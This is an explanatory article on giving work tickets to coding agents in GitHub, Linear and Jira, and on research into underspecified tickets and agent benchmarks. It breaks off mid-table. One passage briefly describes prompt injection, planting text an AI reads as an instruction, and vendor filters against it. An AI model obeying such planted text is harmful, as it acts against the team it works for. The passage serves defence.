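# Work tickets as instructions for autonomous coding agents

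## What happens when a work ticket is given to a coding agent?

An issue tracker is a shared database of the work a software team has to do or might do later. Each record is a work ticket, a request for one piece of work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. GitHub and Linear call the record an issue, and Atlassian's Jira calls it a work item. Engineers, support staff, salespeople and monitoring programs all create tickets. Issue trackers were built on the assumption that a person would read the tickets. Increasingly, the reader is a coding agent, an AI system that reads a task, explores a code repository, edits and tests the code, and submits a change with little or no supervision.

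Most of what the reporter (the person or program that wrote the ticket) wanted to communicate is in the title and a free-text description, though trackers usually require only the title. People use the comment thread below the description to add details, argue, and sometimes change the request without updating the description. The ticket also has structured fields, such as a status, a priority, an assignee who is to do the work, and links to related tickets and documents. Some teams add acceptance criteria, the stated conditions by which reviewers will judge the finished change.

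In an invented example, a company sells software over the web, and its customers can export their data as a file. One ticket in the company's tracker reads, in full: "Exports time out for large accounts. Please fix." A support worker wrote it after a customer complained. A product manager, who decides what the team works on next, set its priority to high, and the team lead assigned it to a coding agent. Another team owns part of the export code, and nobody on that team has seen the ticket.

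If the lead had given the ticket to a human developer, the developer would have made a branch (a separate line of the code to work on), changed the code there and opened a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main code. Automated tests typically run on it, and a reviewer reads the changed lines and may ask for revisions. After approval, somebody merges the change and closes the ticket. An agent follows the same steps, but the start differs in what the agent can read, whether it can learn more once it has begun, and who decided that it should begin. GitHub, Linear and Jira handle these points differently, and all three change almost monthly. As of early December 2026, they worked as follows.

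### GitHub

GitHub's own agent is Copilot cloud agent. The team lead opens the issue, clicks "Assignees" and picks Copilot from the list, the same way they would assign a colleague. A dialog then lets the lead choose a repository and branch and add optional guidance, such as which files to leave alone. According to GitHub, Copilot receives the issue's title, its description, any comments posted before it was assigned, and the lead's added guidance. It also uses any custom instructions in the repository, which are standing notes on things like coding style and how to run the tests.

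After that, Copilot does not see new comments on the issue, and GitHub advises anyone with new information to put it in a comment on the pull request. This is easy for the team lead but harder for the support worker, who may learn an hour later that the customer needs the whole file for an audit on Friday. The support worker will naturally write this on the issue, where everyone following it except Copilot will see it. Commenting on the pull request instead would not help much, because Copilot responds only to comments from people with write access to the repository, which support staff often lack.

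Copilot works in a temporary development environment where it can read the code, change it and run the tests. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists some hard limits. A session lasts at most 59 minutes. Copilot can change only one repository per run and opens exactly one pull request per task. By default, it can also draw context, such as old issues and pull requests, only from that repository, although an administrator can widen this. So if the other team keeps its share of the export code in a separate repository, Copilot cannot fix a fault there, and unless an administrator has changed the settings, it cannot read the code there either.

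When Copilot finishes, it requests a review from the person who assigned the issue. The team's automated workflows, which may have access to passwords and other secrets, do not run on the new pull request until someone approves them, though teams can turn off this requirement.

### Linear

Linear, a tracker that also hosts other companies' agents, organizes the exchange around an "agent session", a record of one run that both the agent and people can add to. Senthil Nathan explains in *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK* that, before adopting this design, Linear sent agents the same notifications a human user would have received. Each agent's developer had to work out what a comment was about, which issue it belonged to and where a reply should go. Some agents answered with an emoji and some never answered.

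A session now opens automatically when a person mentions the agent or delegates an issue to it. The term is "delegates" because a human remains the ticket's assignee. According to Linear's *Developing the Agent Interaction*, the opening message can include the issue, the comment that triggered the session, earlier comments and guidance, which is a field for standing instructions from the workspace or team, such as which repository to use for which kind of change. Linear's *Agent platform* gives team guidance priority where the two overlap. It also notes that Linear passes all the guidance to the agent, but what the agent does with it depends on whoever built the agent.

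Linear marks the session unresponsive if the agent doesn't respond within ten seconds. Anyone viewing the issue can then see the session's state: pending, active, awaiting input, error or complete. The agent reports by posting five types of entry: thoughts, actions, final responses, errors and "elicitations", which are requests for clarification or confirmation. A person's answer becomes a new prompt in the same session. People can also send a stop signal, after which the agent should halt and report its progress.

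An agent given the export ticket therefore has a proper place to ask what counts as "large" and can get an answer while the work is still open, though the design doesn't require it to ask.

Linear also has its own agent, which has written code since June 2026. It starts from the issue, its discussion and any linked context, such as customer requests and product decisions. Saarinen writes in *Now Linear writes the code, too* that anyone on the team can follow the session and redirect it. Copilot can take Linear issues as well, and people can steer a running session by mentioning Copilot in a new comment on the Linear issue. On GitHub, new comments on the issue don't reach Copilot after assignment. This cut-off therefore depends on how the tracker and agent are connected, and a team that switches trackers may gain or lose the ability to steer the same agent through issue comments.

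### Jira

Jira works with several coding agents, including Claude, Copilot, Cursor and Atlassian's own Jira Coding Agent. A person can choose an agent from a menu on the work item or call one by typing its name in a comment. An agent called in a comment refers to that comment and may also use the item's description and attachments, according to Atlassian's *Collaborate on work items with AI agents*.

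Different agents receive different information from a ticket. Claude, for example, gets the summary (Jira's word for the title), the description, the comments and the connected repository, according to Atlassian's release note. Atlassian's launch post says Claude also reads the acceptance criteria and relevant engineering standards, where these exist. Claude then copies the repository into an isolated environment, makes its changes on a separate branch and opens a draft pull request, posting progress on the work item. People do the final review and the merge. Atlassian's *Context engineering for coding agents* recommends putting the goal in the description and the acceptance criteria in a checklist. The export ticket's description contains a complaint instead of a goal, and the ticket has no checklist.

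The other way to send a Jira ticket to an agent is through an automation rule, which has a trigger, optional conditions and a sequence of actions. Atlassian's *Connect any coding agent to your system of record* explains that these actions can now include calling Copilot, Cursor or Claude. The trigger can be a time of day or an event, such as a new work item, a new label or a changed status. The rule can also include written instructions for the agent. In one of Atlassian's examples, the agent first checks whether the work item lacks context. If it does, the agent posts a comment and labels the item "Needs Refinement"; if it is ready, the agent writes the fix. A rule like that would probably flag the export ticket. A simpler rule that sends every new high-priority bug straight to an agent would have it start work with only the ticket's eight words as instructions.

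### Starting an agent with nobody there

When the team lead assigned the export ticket by hand, at least one person read those eight words and judged them sufficient. All three trackers now let a team send a ticket to an agent without that check.

GitHub introduced its version in June 2026. An automation is a stored prompt that starts Copilot every hour, day or week, or whenever someone opens an issue or opens or updates a pull request (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Two months later, GitHub also let comments containing specified text start an automation (*Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026). GitHub's documentation explains how a script can do something similar by creating an issue and assigning it to Copilot in a single request.

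Linear launched "Loops" in July and has since renamed them Automations. Linear's *Automations* lists schedules, issue changes, Slack messages, emoji reactions and signals from outside programs among the possible triggers. One ready-made example waits for a new bug report, searches the code for the cause and, if it finds one, delegates the repair. Linear uses a similar first pass on its own product and reports that it resolves roughly 30% of incoming bug reports (Linear, 2026). This is a vendor's figure, covers only its own software and reporters, and comes without a definition of "resolve". It shows that the arrangement is in real use, but it is weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

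In Jira, a workflow transition, the step that moves a ticket from one status to the next, can also trigger an agent. In *Introducing: Agents in Jira* (2026), Atlassian presents this as removing the need to start the agent manually. But someone still moves the ticket, quite possibly without thinking of that as an instruction to an agent.

Atlassian's "always-on" features, announced on September 10, 2026, go the furthest. Atlassian describes "agent loops" that continuously scan the backlog, the pile of work nobody has started, for well-defined, unassigned work items, without waiting for an event to trigger them. The loop hands each item to Jira Coding Agent, which writes and tests the change, then opens a pull request for people to review. The announcement does not explain how a loop decides that an item is well defined. At the time, only customers in a private early-access program had the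 new Jira features, which SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian upgrades AI coding agents for always-on software development* (2026) called "upcoming". The automation rules, by contrast, are open to paying Jira customers who have Atlassian's AI features switched on.

In all these arrangements, a person writes the rule beforehand and a person usually reviews the pull request afterwards, but nobody reads the particular ticket in between to decide whether it makes sense. Vendors have added some filters at that point, mainly for security. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* says that automations run only in private and internal repositories and by default ignore events from people without write access. These limits are meant to make prompt injection harder, in which someone plants text where an AI system will read it and treat it as an instruction. Linear similarly requires teams to approve outside sources,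 such as email, before issues from them can trigger anything. These filters check who sent the ticket, so a well-meant but very vague request from a trusted colleague still gets through.

### What a colleague would know

A human developer who picked up the export ticket would start from the same eight words, but she could also draw on context that the tracker doesn't record. She may have heard over lunch that a very large customer joined last month, or remember that the team raised the time limit on exports last year and slowed the database for everybody. She knows that the other team wants advance notice of changes to its code, and that the product manager cares about this customer because a contract is up for renewal. If she is still unsure, she can ask the support worker in person.

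The companies that sell these tools say much the same. In its product announcement, Atlassian writes that agents without context solve the ticket "too literally" and miss architectural constraints, producing a pull request that looks plausible until a senior engineer spends an hour unwinding it. In *Atlassian introduces 'always-on' capabilities for agentic development workflows* (Woollacott, 2026), Taroon Mandhana, Atlassian's technology chief for AI, says that organizational context is a bigger bottleneck than the intelligence of the models. Atlassian and Linear both sell a remedy, which is to connect the agent to documents, chat channels and code as well as the ticket. This should help when the missing context was written down, but the agent still can't find a decision that the team made aloud and never recorded.

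An agent can search a large codebase and a long trail of linked tickets faster than a new employee can. It lacks most of the background to the work, but so would a contractor in her first week, working from another country. The contractor knows she is new, though, and her colleagues know it too and expect questions.

The ticket "Exports time out for large accounts. Please fix" doesn't include the size of the accounts. If exports fail at 50,000 records, a more efficient database query may be enough, but at 50 million the company may have to build the file in the background and send the customer a link. The ticket doesn't name a file format either, and perhaps only the spreadsheet version fails. The agent also can't tell from the ticket whether a partial export would do, such as one file per year, or whether a customer who now waits at the screen would accept a file that arrives twenty minutes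 later. Nobody has stated how fast the export must be, or whether the agent may change the other team's code.

The agent can settle a few of these alone. The code will show which formats exist and where the time limit is set, and server logs, if the agent can read them, may show which accounts fail. The customer knows whether a late or partial file is useful, the product manager knows how much delay the company is willing to defend, and the other team knows what else depends on its code. Without asking them, the agent could raise the time limit from thirty seconds to ten minutes, pass every existing test and open a pull request. That change would fit the ticket's wording, but it might be the same change that slowed the database last year.

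## What do tickets leave out, and why?

The export ticket is underspecified, meaning that it lacks information a competent engineer would need to produce the intended result. This is not unusual. Researchers in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with working out and recording what a system should do, studied texts like it long before coding agents existed.

### Kinds of defect

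*Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (Kalinowski, Curty and colleagues, 2017) sorts the defects that reviewers find in requirements into five classes: omission, ambiguity, inconsistent information, incorrect fact and extraneous information. Extraneous information, such as a remark about the company logo in a ticket about exports, mostly wastes the reader's time, so the table below replaces that class with unverifiable wording, which the international requirements standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 warns against. All the tickets come from the invented export company.

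| Defect | Example ticket | The trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Exports time out for large accounts. Please fix." | No account size, file format or target time |
| Ambiguity | "Let admins export accounts with invoices." | Either accounts plus their invoices, or only those accounts that have invoices |
| Inconsistency | "Put the full account history in one file of at most 10,000 rows." | Impossible for any account with a longer history |
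| Incorrect fact | "Exports have failed since Tuesday's release, so roll it back." | The failures began on Monday |
| Unverifiable wording | "Make exports reasonably fast." | No test can settle what "reasonably" means |

A careful reader can spot the ambiguity and the unverifiable wording in the text, but has to look up when the failures began to catch the incorrect fact. Omissions are the hardest to see because there is no faulty word to point to, and many are deliberate. Almost every ticket has implicit requirements, which are conditions the change must meet although the ticket does not state them. For example, nobody bothers to write that one customer's export must not contain another customer's data.

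### Requirement smells

Programmers use "code smell" for a visible symptom of poor code, such as duplicated lines. In *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells*, Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to requirements. They define a requirement smell as a sign of poor quality that may lead to a defect, with a specific location in the text and a specific detection method. Their smells, based on the ISO standard's advice about language, include subjective words ("user friendly"), loopholes ("as far as possible"), open-ended terms ("sufficient") and pronouns with no clear referent. "Large" in the export ticket would count as an ambiguous adjective.

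Their program, Smella, searches for smells using word lists and grammatical analysis and marks them the way a spelling checker marks typos. The researchers ran it on about 250,000 words of requirements from Daimler, Wacker Chemie, the software company TechDivision and student projects. It flagged roughly 44 places per thousand words. On average, 59% of the flags were correct, and the program found 82% of the smells the researchers had found by hand. Practitioners at TechDivision reviewed 20 of the flags and considered 65% of them relevant. One flag was on a request to display some checkboxes "more clearly", which the practitioners said no developer could implement properly.

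A checker like this misses most omissions. Femmer and colleagues thought no tool could detect missing or wrong information about a business unless someone first wrote that knowledge down formally. A current language model can guess much of it from general knowledge, but general knowledge doesn't include what this particular customer will accept.

Some apparent gaps also depend on the reader. In one TechDivision ticket, two of the researchers could not work out what "their" referred to, but both practitioners who knew the system understood it at once.

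### What developers need and what reporters supply

*What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) surveyed people from the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. The researchers wrote to 872 developers who had each handled at least 50 bug reports, and to 1,354 reporters who had each filed at least 25 and handled none. Of these, 156 developers and 310 reporters replied. After discarding replies that contradicted themselves, the researchers had 130 developers and 215 reporters left.

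Both groups saw the same list of 16 items that a bug report might contain. Developers marked the ones they had used and up to three that had helped most. Reporters marked the ones they had supplied, the ones that were hardest to supply, and the ones they believed developers needed most.

Developers got the most help from steps to reproduce the bug, test cases and stack traces, which list the function calls in progress when a program fails. Reporters found these items among the hardest to provide. The researchers ranked the items by how much they helped developers and by how often reporters supplied them. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero, where 1 would mean the same order. Yet reporters' beliefs about what developers needed matched the developers' own ranking well, with a correlation of 0.84.

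So most of these reporters knew what to include but had trouble getting it. A stack trace may be in a log file that the reporter doesn't know how to find. The sample probably makes reporters look better informed than they usually are, since someone who has filed 25 bug reports knows more about reporting bugs than a support worker passing on a customer's complaint.

Incomplete information was by far the most common problem developers encountered. One wrote, "The biggest causes of delay are not wrong information, but absent information." Still, when developers rated 289 real reports from their own projects, the most common ratings were "neutral" and "good".

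### The questions developers asked

Developers often made up for a poor report by asking questions in the comments. For *Information Needs in Bug Reports*, Breu, Premraj and colleagues (2010) randomly sampled 300 reports each from Eclipse and Mozilla and read every comment. They collected 947 questions and sorted them into eight categories.

| Category | Typical subject | Share of questions | Answered |
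|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Possible fixes, reviews of a patch | 25% | 79% |
| Debugging | How the program behaves, requests to rerun it | 19% | 66% |
| Missing information | Software version, steps to reproduce | 15% | 62% |
| Clarification | What the reporter meant | 12% | 63% |
| Triaging | Whether it is a duplicate, who should fix it | 10% | 63% |
| Status | Progress, target release | 8% | 70% |
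| Resolution | Whether the bug still occurs | 7% | 56% |
| Process | Procedures and permissions | 3% | 64% |

Missing information and clarification, the two categories that deal most directly with defects in the report, make up 27% of the questions. People answered 68% of all questions, counting any reply as an answer, whatever its quality. Of those answers, 34% came within an hour and 79% within a day. In the Mozilla project, only half of the questions put to users got a reply.

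Work often stopped when the reporter didn't reply to developers' questions. On one Mozilla report, developers asked six questions and heard nothing. After several months, a developer guessed that the problem had gone away and closed the report. On another, a developer warned that the team might have to close the report if no answer came. The reporter then answered some of the questions, and the team soon resolved the bug.

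In *An Empirical Study on the Issue Reports with Questions Raised*, Huang, da Costa and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. They used a program to search the comments on 519,645 resolved reports from Linux, Firefox and Eclipse for sentences ending in a question mark. Developers had asked questions on about 30% of the reports, and those reports took longer to resolve and involved more people. It's not clear how much of the delay came from waiting for answers, because difficult bugs also attract more questions.

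The missing information also differed by project. Firefox developers most often asked about safe mode, which switches off add-ons, while Linux developers mostly asked about configuration and drivers.

### How practitioners rank the problem

Bug reports are only one kind of ticket, and open-source projects are an unusual kind of organization. The NaPiRE survey ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), which researchers repeat across many countries, mostly covers companies. For the 2014/15 round, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed answers from 228 organizations in 10 countries. Each respondent picked the five most critical problems from a list of 21.

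Respondents chose incomplete or hidden requirements most often (48%). Of the 109 who chose this problem, 43 said it had caused a project to fail. The next most common choices were poor communication between the project team and the customer (41%), changing goals (33%), requirements that were too abstract (33%), and lack of time (32%).

Respondents described the causes in their own words. Across all the problems, they most often blamed lack of time (18% of organizations) and the inexperience (18%) or weak qualifications (14%) of the people handling requirements. For incomplete or hidden requirements, the researchers counted 91 reported causes, and none dominated. Weak qualifications and inexperience each accounted for about 9%, and time pressure for about 5%. Less common causes were stakeholders with little understanding of the business, poor methods of finding out what people need, and the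 lack of any check for completeness.

In the survey, agile organizations, which plan in short cycles and write less down in advance, reported incomplete requirements about as often as organizations that plan the whole project first. Among large organizations, 44% of the agile ones and 47% of the plan-driven ones chose this problem. Among small ones, the figures were 60% and 64%, although only 11 small organizations were plan-driven. These are opinions about whole projects, so they don't show how many individual tickets had gaps, but they do suggest that writing longer documents doesn't solve the problem.

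### Why short tickets often make sense

Some of these gaps come from haste or inexperience, but a sensible team will also leave things out on purpose, in part because writing takes time. Suppose a team creates 100 tickets, and twenty more minutes of writing on each would prevent every later question. The extra writing would take about 33 hours. If the team keeps the tickets short and 30 of them lead to a question that takes two people fifteen minutes each, answering them would take 15 hours. The short tickets would save about 18 hours of work, although some of the work would finish later because people had to wait. The minutes are invented, but 30 in 100 is roughly the proportion that Huang and colleagues found.

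That colleague also knows things the ticket doesn't need to repeat. Smella flagged the wording of one TechDivision ticket that told developers to spend as little effort as possible. The practitioners explained that the customer did not want to pay much for the feature, and they saw no reason to change the wording. Knowing the writer helps too. Several developers told Zimmermann and colleagues that well-known reporters get more attention, and one said this was true even when the report is vague.

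Other details don't exist yet when someone writes the ticket. The right repair for the export, for instance, depends on measurements nobody has made. In the bug reports that Breu and colleagues studied, developers tended to ask for missing information early and discuss fixes later. About a third of the questions on resolved reports came in the second half of the report's life. Customers also change their minds, or discover what they want only when they see something that works. Anyone writing a long specification on the first day would have to guess at all this, and somebody would have to correct it later.

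Agile practice turned this into a principle. A user story is a short description of something a user wants to do, usually with the reason. Alistair Cockburn dates his phrase "A user story is a promise for a conversation" to 1998, when he visited the first project to use Extreme Programming, an agile method. O'Reilly's *Stories Are Promises for Conversation*, an extract from the handbook *Extreme Programming Installed*, recommends writing a couple of sentences on a card and calls the conversations between customer and programmers by far the more important part.

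In *Essential XP*, Ron Jeffries divides a story into card, conversation and confirmation, a formula that the Agile Alliance dates to 2001. He writes, "The card does not contain all the information that makes up the requirement." The confirmation is a test that the finished work does what the customer wanted.

This arrangement depends on having someone to talk to. In Extreme Programming, the customer worked on site with the programmers. A support worker who writes eight words about a timeout and then goes off shift has written the card but isn't there for the conversation. The writer saves a few minutes, but the reader loses more, and nobody can tell from the text alone whether the ticket is short by choice or through carelessness.

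### Does this apply to coding agents?

An agent that works from a team's tickets gets the same incomplete information the team's programmers did. The percentages from Eclipse and Mozilla may not hold in a company's tracker in 2026, where the reporters are often colleagues and some programs attach logs automatically. But reporters still leave things out for the same reasons, which have little to do with whether a person or an agent does the programming.

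Many of the debugging questions in the study by Breu and colleagues were about the code or were requests to rerun the program with different settings. An agent with a working test environment can often find these answers itself. Old tickets can also supply missing information. Zimmermann and colleagues found that duplicate reports in Eclipse, which teams usually just close, added an average of 0.9 stack traces to each original report.

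The conversation is harder to replace. The agent has to notice that something is missing and ask about it, the question has to reach someone who knows the answer, and that person has to reply while the answer is still useful. Timing alone is a problem for an agent like Copilot, whose sessions end within an hour. On Eclipse and Mozilla, only about 23% of questions got any reply that quickly. Colleagues in a company may well answer faster than open-source volunteers. A reviewer can also correct the agent on the pull request, but by then it has already chosen an interpretation and built on it.

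The stated reason for a request may matter more to an agent than it did to people. Femmer and colleagues found that 290 of 1,082 user stories gave no reason, and that the reasons given were worded especially vaguely. The TechDivision practitioners didn't mind, since they used the reason only as background. They already knew why the customer wanted something, or could ask. For an agent choosing between two designs, the reason may be the only written clue to which one the customer would prefer.

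When a question on a Mozilla report went unanswered, the report usually sat idle or someone closed it, so anyone who looked could see that the work had stopped. An agent that doesn't ask can instead go straight to a plausible pull request with its guess somewhere in the code.

Short tickets would save less time if the agent guessed instead of asking. Suppose an agent takes the same 100 tickets and guesses wrong on all 30 that need a question. Atlassian's own warning about agents without context says a wrong guess takes up an hour of a senior engineer's time. At that rate, the wrong guesses would take 30 hours, and the 18 hours that short tickets saved would shrink to three. To match the time saved with conversations, the agent would have to guess right on half of those 30 tickets, and reviewers would have to catch every wrong guess before the merge.

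## Which gaps hurt an agent's work, and what makes a ticket ready?

A coding agent can do without many of the details that tickets leave out, but some gaps hurt its work. For some time, researchers could learn little about which gaps matter from the best-known test of coding agents, because its makers had removed the vaguest tickets.

### The tickets a benchmark removed

SWE-bench (2023) gives an agent the text of a real GitHub issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The agent changes the code and succeeds if the result passes tests it can't see. Those tests come from the fix that the project's developers merged.

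In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of these tasks. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. By this strict standard, 38.3% of the issues were too underspecified to be a fair test, and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample for these and other faults and took 500 of the remaining tasks for a new version, SWE-bench Verified.

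One issue in the original set reported that the "copy" setting in the scikit-learn library had no effect. To pass, an agent had to add a warning that the setting would soon be removed, using the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

Removing such tasks made sense for comparing models. But SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard benchmark for new models, uses tickets that people picked for clarity. When a team gives an agent its whole backlog, the tickets haven't been filtered this way.

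### Requirements nobody wrote down

Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, left the gaps in place and studied how agents handled them. Their benchmark, from August 2026, has 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java repositories. Agents get the original issues, which average about 300 words.

The researchers asked ten experienced engineers at large technology companies which omissions from issues most often lead to wrong code, and sorted the answers into six categories. AI agents then compared each issue with the change that the developers eventually merged, and wrote down the unstated requirements as questions and answers. Another agent checked each requirement against the evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed them all. The average task had 4.53 unstated requirements. The questions below apply the categories to the invented export ticket.

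| Category | Average per task | A question the export ticket leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | 1.21 | Should small exports still download at once? |
| Interface and protocol | 0.99 | Do other programs rely on the current export address? |
| Technical context | 0.72 | How long may one database query run? |
| Business semantics | 0.60 | Does "account" include closed sub-accounts? |
| Data-structure semantics | 0.54 | Does an empty field mean zero or unknown? |
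| Code structure and naming | 0.47 | Does the fix belong in the shared export module? |

One of the real tasks comes from OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning up messy data. A user reported that OpenRefine still removed spaces from the beginning and end of fields when importing tab-separated files, even with the trimming setting off. The issue didn't mention comma-separated files, which go through the same importer, or state the requirement that their behavior stay the same. The developers' fix added two lines to the part that handles tab-separated files. An agent that changed the whole importer would have solved the user's problem but might have caused problems for everyone who imports comma-separated files.

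Zhou and colleagues paired each of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with six language models and ran each pairing twice on every task. A task counted as resolved if the tests for the new behavior passed and no old test broke. The 18 pairings resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average, ranging from 17.8% for the worst to 49.7% for the best, OpenCode with Kimi K3.

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the record of each failed run alongside the list of unstated requirements and a reference plan. It identified the earliest stage where the run went wrong: understanding the requirements, planning, writing the code, or something else, such as a timeout. For most pairings, missed requirements were the largest group. Depending on the pairing, they accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, including successful ones. Coding errors accounted for 7.4% to 37.4% and planning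 errors for 5.5% to 17.8%. When people labeled 50 of the failed runs, their labels matched the model's on 46.

Classifying each failed run by its earliest error probably overstates how much missed requirements mattered. Suppose an agent overlooks that small exports should still download at once, and then writes a faulty database query. The run counts as a requirements failure, but it would still have failed if the ticket had mentioned small exports. The researchers would have had to add the missing points and run the agents again to learn how many runs a fuller ticket would have rescued.

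Zhou and colleagues also drew their list of requirements from the change that developers merged, so it may include choices that another competent engineer would have made differently. If an agent had repaired scikit-learn's "copy" setting instead of retiring it, OpenAI's reviewers would have blamed the test, but a judge working from the merged change could say that the agent missed an implicit requirement. The researchers did screen out points that gave away the implementation. But their results don't show which requirements an agent could have worked out from the code and which only a person could have told it. The agents also had nobody to ask. Other benchmarks, such as Ambig-SWE, test what happens when agents can ask someone.

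*When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, a study of much longer instructions, also supports this. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 tasks from company codebases, each with a full requirements document, and scored the results against 750 acceptance conditions that the agents couldn't see. Eight models averaged 75.0 out of 100 on tasks where they had to infer fewer than a quarter of the conditions, and 56.8 where they had to infer more than half. The length of the document and the size of the change made almost no difference to the scores.

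That comparison rests on only 43 tasks, and the ones with many implied conditions may be harder in other ways. Even the best model met the researchers' standard for complete delivery on 6 of them. Unfinished code and parts the agent never connected to the rest of the system accounted for 72% of the lost credit. It's uncertain how much of that loss a clearer document would have prevented.

### Which details are worth adding

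In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) did change the text and rerun the agents. They took 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-Bench Pro, sorted each issue's sentences into fields, and removed the fields one at a time. Because the code and tests stayed the same, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of different tickets.

The 192 bug reports had five fields: the observed failure, the desired behavior, steps to reproduce the bug, the environment (such as software versions), and everything else. Removing the last three lowered the average success rate across four models by only 1.8 percentage points. Removing the desired behavior as well lowered it by another 8.0 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate, for example, fell from 56.6% to 48.1%.

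For the 189 feature requests, the extra information that helped was the motivation, the reason someone wanted the feature. Leaving it out lowered performance by an average of 3.4 points. One model dropped 7.1 points, and the drops for the other three were small enough to be chance. Extra information probably helps less here because a feature request already describes the behavior somebody wants.

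The export ticket only describes a failure, as do most of the requests people type to coding agents. Kim and colleagues examined 718 opening requests from real coding sessions. Only 5.4% of the bug requests stated the desired behavior, and only 8.9% of the feature requests gave a reason. When the researchers cut benchmark issues down to match these requests, the share of tasks that seven models resolved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Most of the models also took slightly more steps, but the extra searching didn't make up for the missing text.

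Eight points may be too high an estimate for an ordinary ticket. SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task to describe the behavior that the hidden tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged that list into the issue. Much of it presumably ended up under "desired behavior", which would then match the tests more closely than a support worker's sentence about what the customer expected. They also left out the strongest models of the time, which may guess missing details better. People in a chat can add a detail in the next message, so their opening requests may be shorter than tickets.

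The result for steps to reproduce is surprising, because the developers whom Zimmermann and colleagues surveyed found them among the most useful things in a bug report. An agent may need them less because it can run the code and reproduce many failures itself. The description of the failure can also still include error messages when the steps are missing. The average is a poor guide to the rare bug that appears only on one version of one operating system, where the environment details may be essential.

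Kim and colleagues also rewrote the formal issues in the casual style of a chat message, keeping all the information, but this made no consistent difference. Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) tested wording more directly in *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They started with 74 clear requirements for four simple games and wrote versions with smells, such as passive sentences and vague verbs. Two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then wrote each game in Java from five sets of requirements, which ranged from no smells to as many as 17 in a set of 25.

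In several cases, more smells went with worse code. On a dice game, DeepSeek-V3 passed 88.0% of the tests with clean requirements and 77.6% with the smelliest set, a drop from 22 requirements out of 25 to about 19. On a card game called Scopa, GPT-4o fell from 72.5% to 57.5%. Other cases showed no clear trend, and no correlation remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With only five sets per game, they could easily have missed a real effect. Neither model ever got the whole dice game right, even with clean requirements.

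Some of the smells also removed information. One clear requirement made the player with the most points the winner, while the smelly version was only "one player shall be the winner". Part of the drop may therefore come from missing content. A team with ten minutes to spend on a ticket would probably do better to add missing information than to polish the existing sentences.

### What Copilot's merged tickets had in common

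These experiments used benchmark tasks. In *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, Sayagh (2025) studied tickets that people had assigned to Copilot, using 3,180 pull requests and the issues behind them. Sayagh drew up 32 criteria, based partly on GitHub's advice to Copilot users, covering how well the issue defines the problem, how to check the result, the technical context, the risks, and links to other material. GPT-5 mini scored every issue from 0 to 5 on each criterion three times, and Sayagh used the majority score.

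The table compares issues that scored 4 or 5 on a criterion with those that scored lower.

| What the issue did well | Difference in merge rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Contained all the information needed to act | +16.7 |
| Asked for one small change with no unrelated goals | +16.4 |
| Asked for a familiar kind of task, such as setting up automated builds | +13.1 |
| Described expected behavior and edge cases | +10.7 |
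| Avoided vague wording | +8.4 |
| Broke the work into concrete steps | +7.6 |
| Identified relevant files or modules | +6.4 |
| Described outside services and libraries involved | −6.9 |
| Gave configuration and version details | −9.4 |
| Gave steps to reproduce the problem | −11.5 |

Copilot's pull requests were merged 77.1% of the time when the issue did well on every criterion associated with more merges, compared with 45.9% when it did poorly on all of them. Pull requests for shorter issues were also merged more often.

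Steps to reproduce are still worth keeping in a ticket, despite the last row. People probably write detailed steps for hard bugs, which an agent is less likely to fix whatever the ticket contains. Similarly, a small, familiar task is easy to describe and to do, so a good description can be correlated with a merge without causing it.

Whether an agent's work is accepted also depends heavily on the project. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 941 fixes that agents had proposed for slow code, and found that a repository's past merge rate for agent pull requests made more difference to acceptance than any measured property of the fix. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

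Sayagh's own predictions show something similar. Given one merged and one rejected pull request, the best model would identify the merged one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy would still be 69% using only the length of the text and the project's history, but 54% using only the criteria on acceptance and validation. A merge is also an imperfect sign of good work, since a reviewer can approve a wrong guess or reject sound code for a feature that isn't a priority.

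GitHub advises people to treat the issue as a prompt and include a clear description, complete acceptance criteria and the files to change, though it adds that Copilot can often find the files itself. Sayagh's data fit that advice but can't show that rewriting a ticket would get its pull request merged. The evidence is strongest for stating the expected behavior, because Kim and colleagues found a benefit when they varied that detail on the same tasks.

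### Templates and acceptance criteria

A template puts headings into a new ticket for the reporter to fill in. Many templates include headings for software versions and steps to reproduce the problem, which reporters often struggle to supply. A template for tickets that may go to an agent could instead begin with questions about what should happen and why it matters. A support worker could answer both after a short talk with the customer, without finding a log file.

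A rough calculation gives an idea of how much effort this is worth. Suppose the answer raises an agent's success rate on bugs by eight percentage points, and each failure takes up an hour of a senior engineer's time, the figure in Atlassian's warning about agents without context. Over 100 tickets, the answers would save eight hours, or just under five minutes per ticket. A sentence that takes two minutes to write would therefore save more time than it takes. Twenty minutes of writing per ticket would have to prevent about 33 failures per 100 tickets to save as much time as it takes, though it could still be sensible for a few risky tickets.

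Acceptance criteria go further. With them, the export ticket might become:

| Line in the ticket | Who can supply it |
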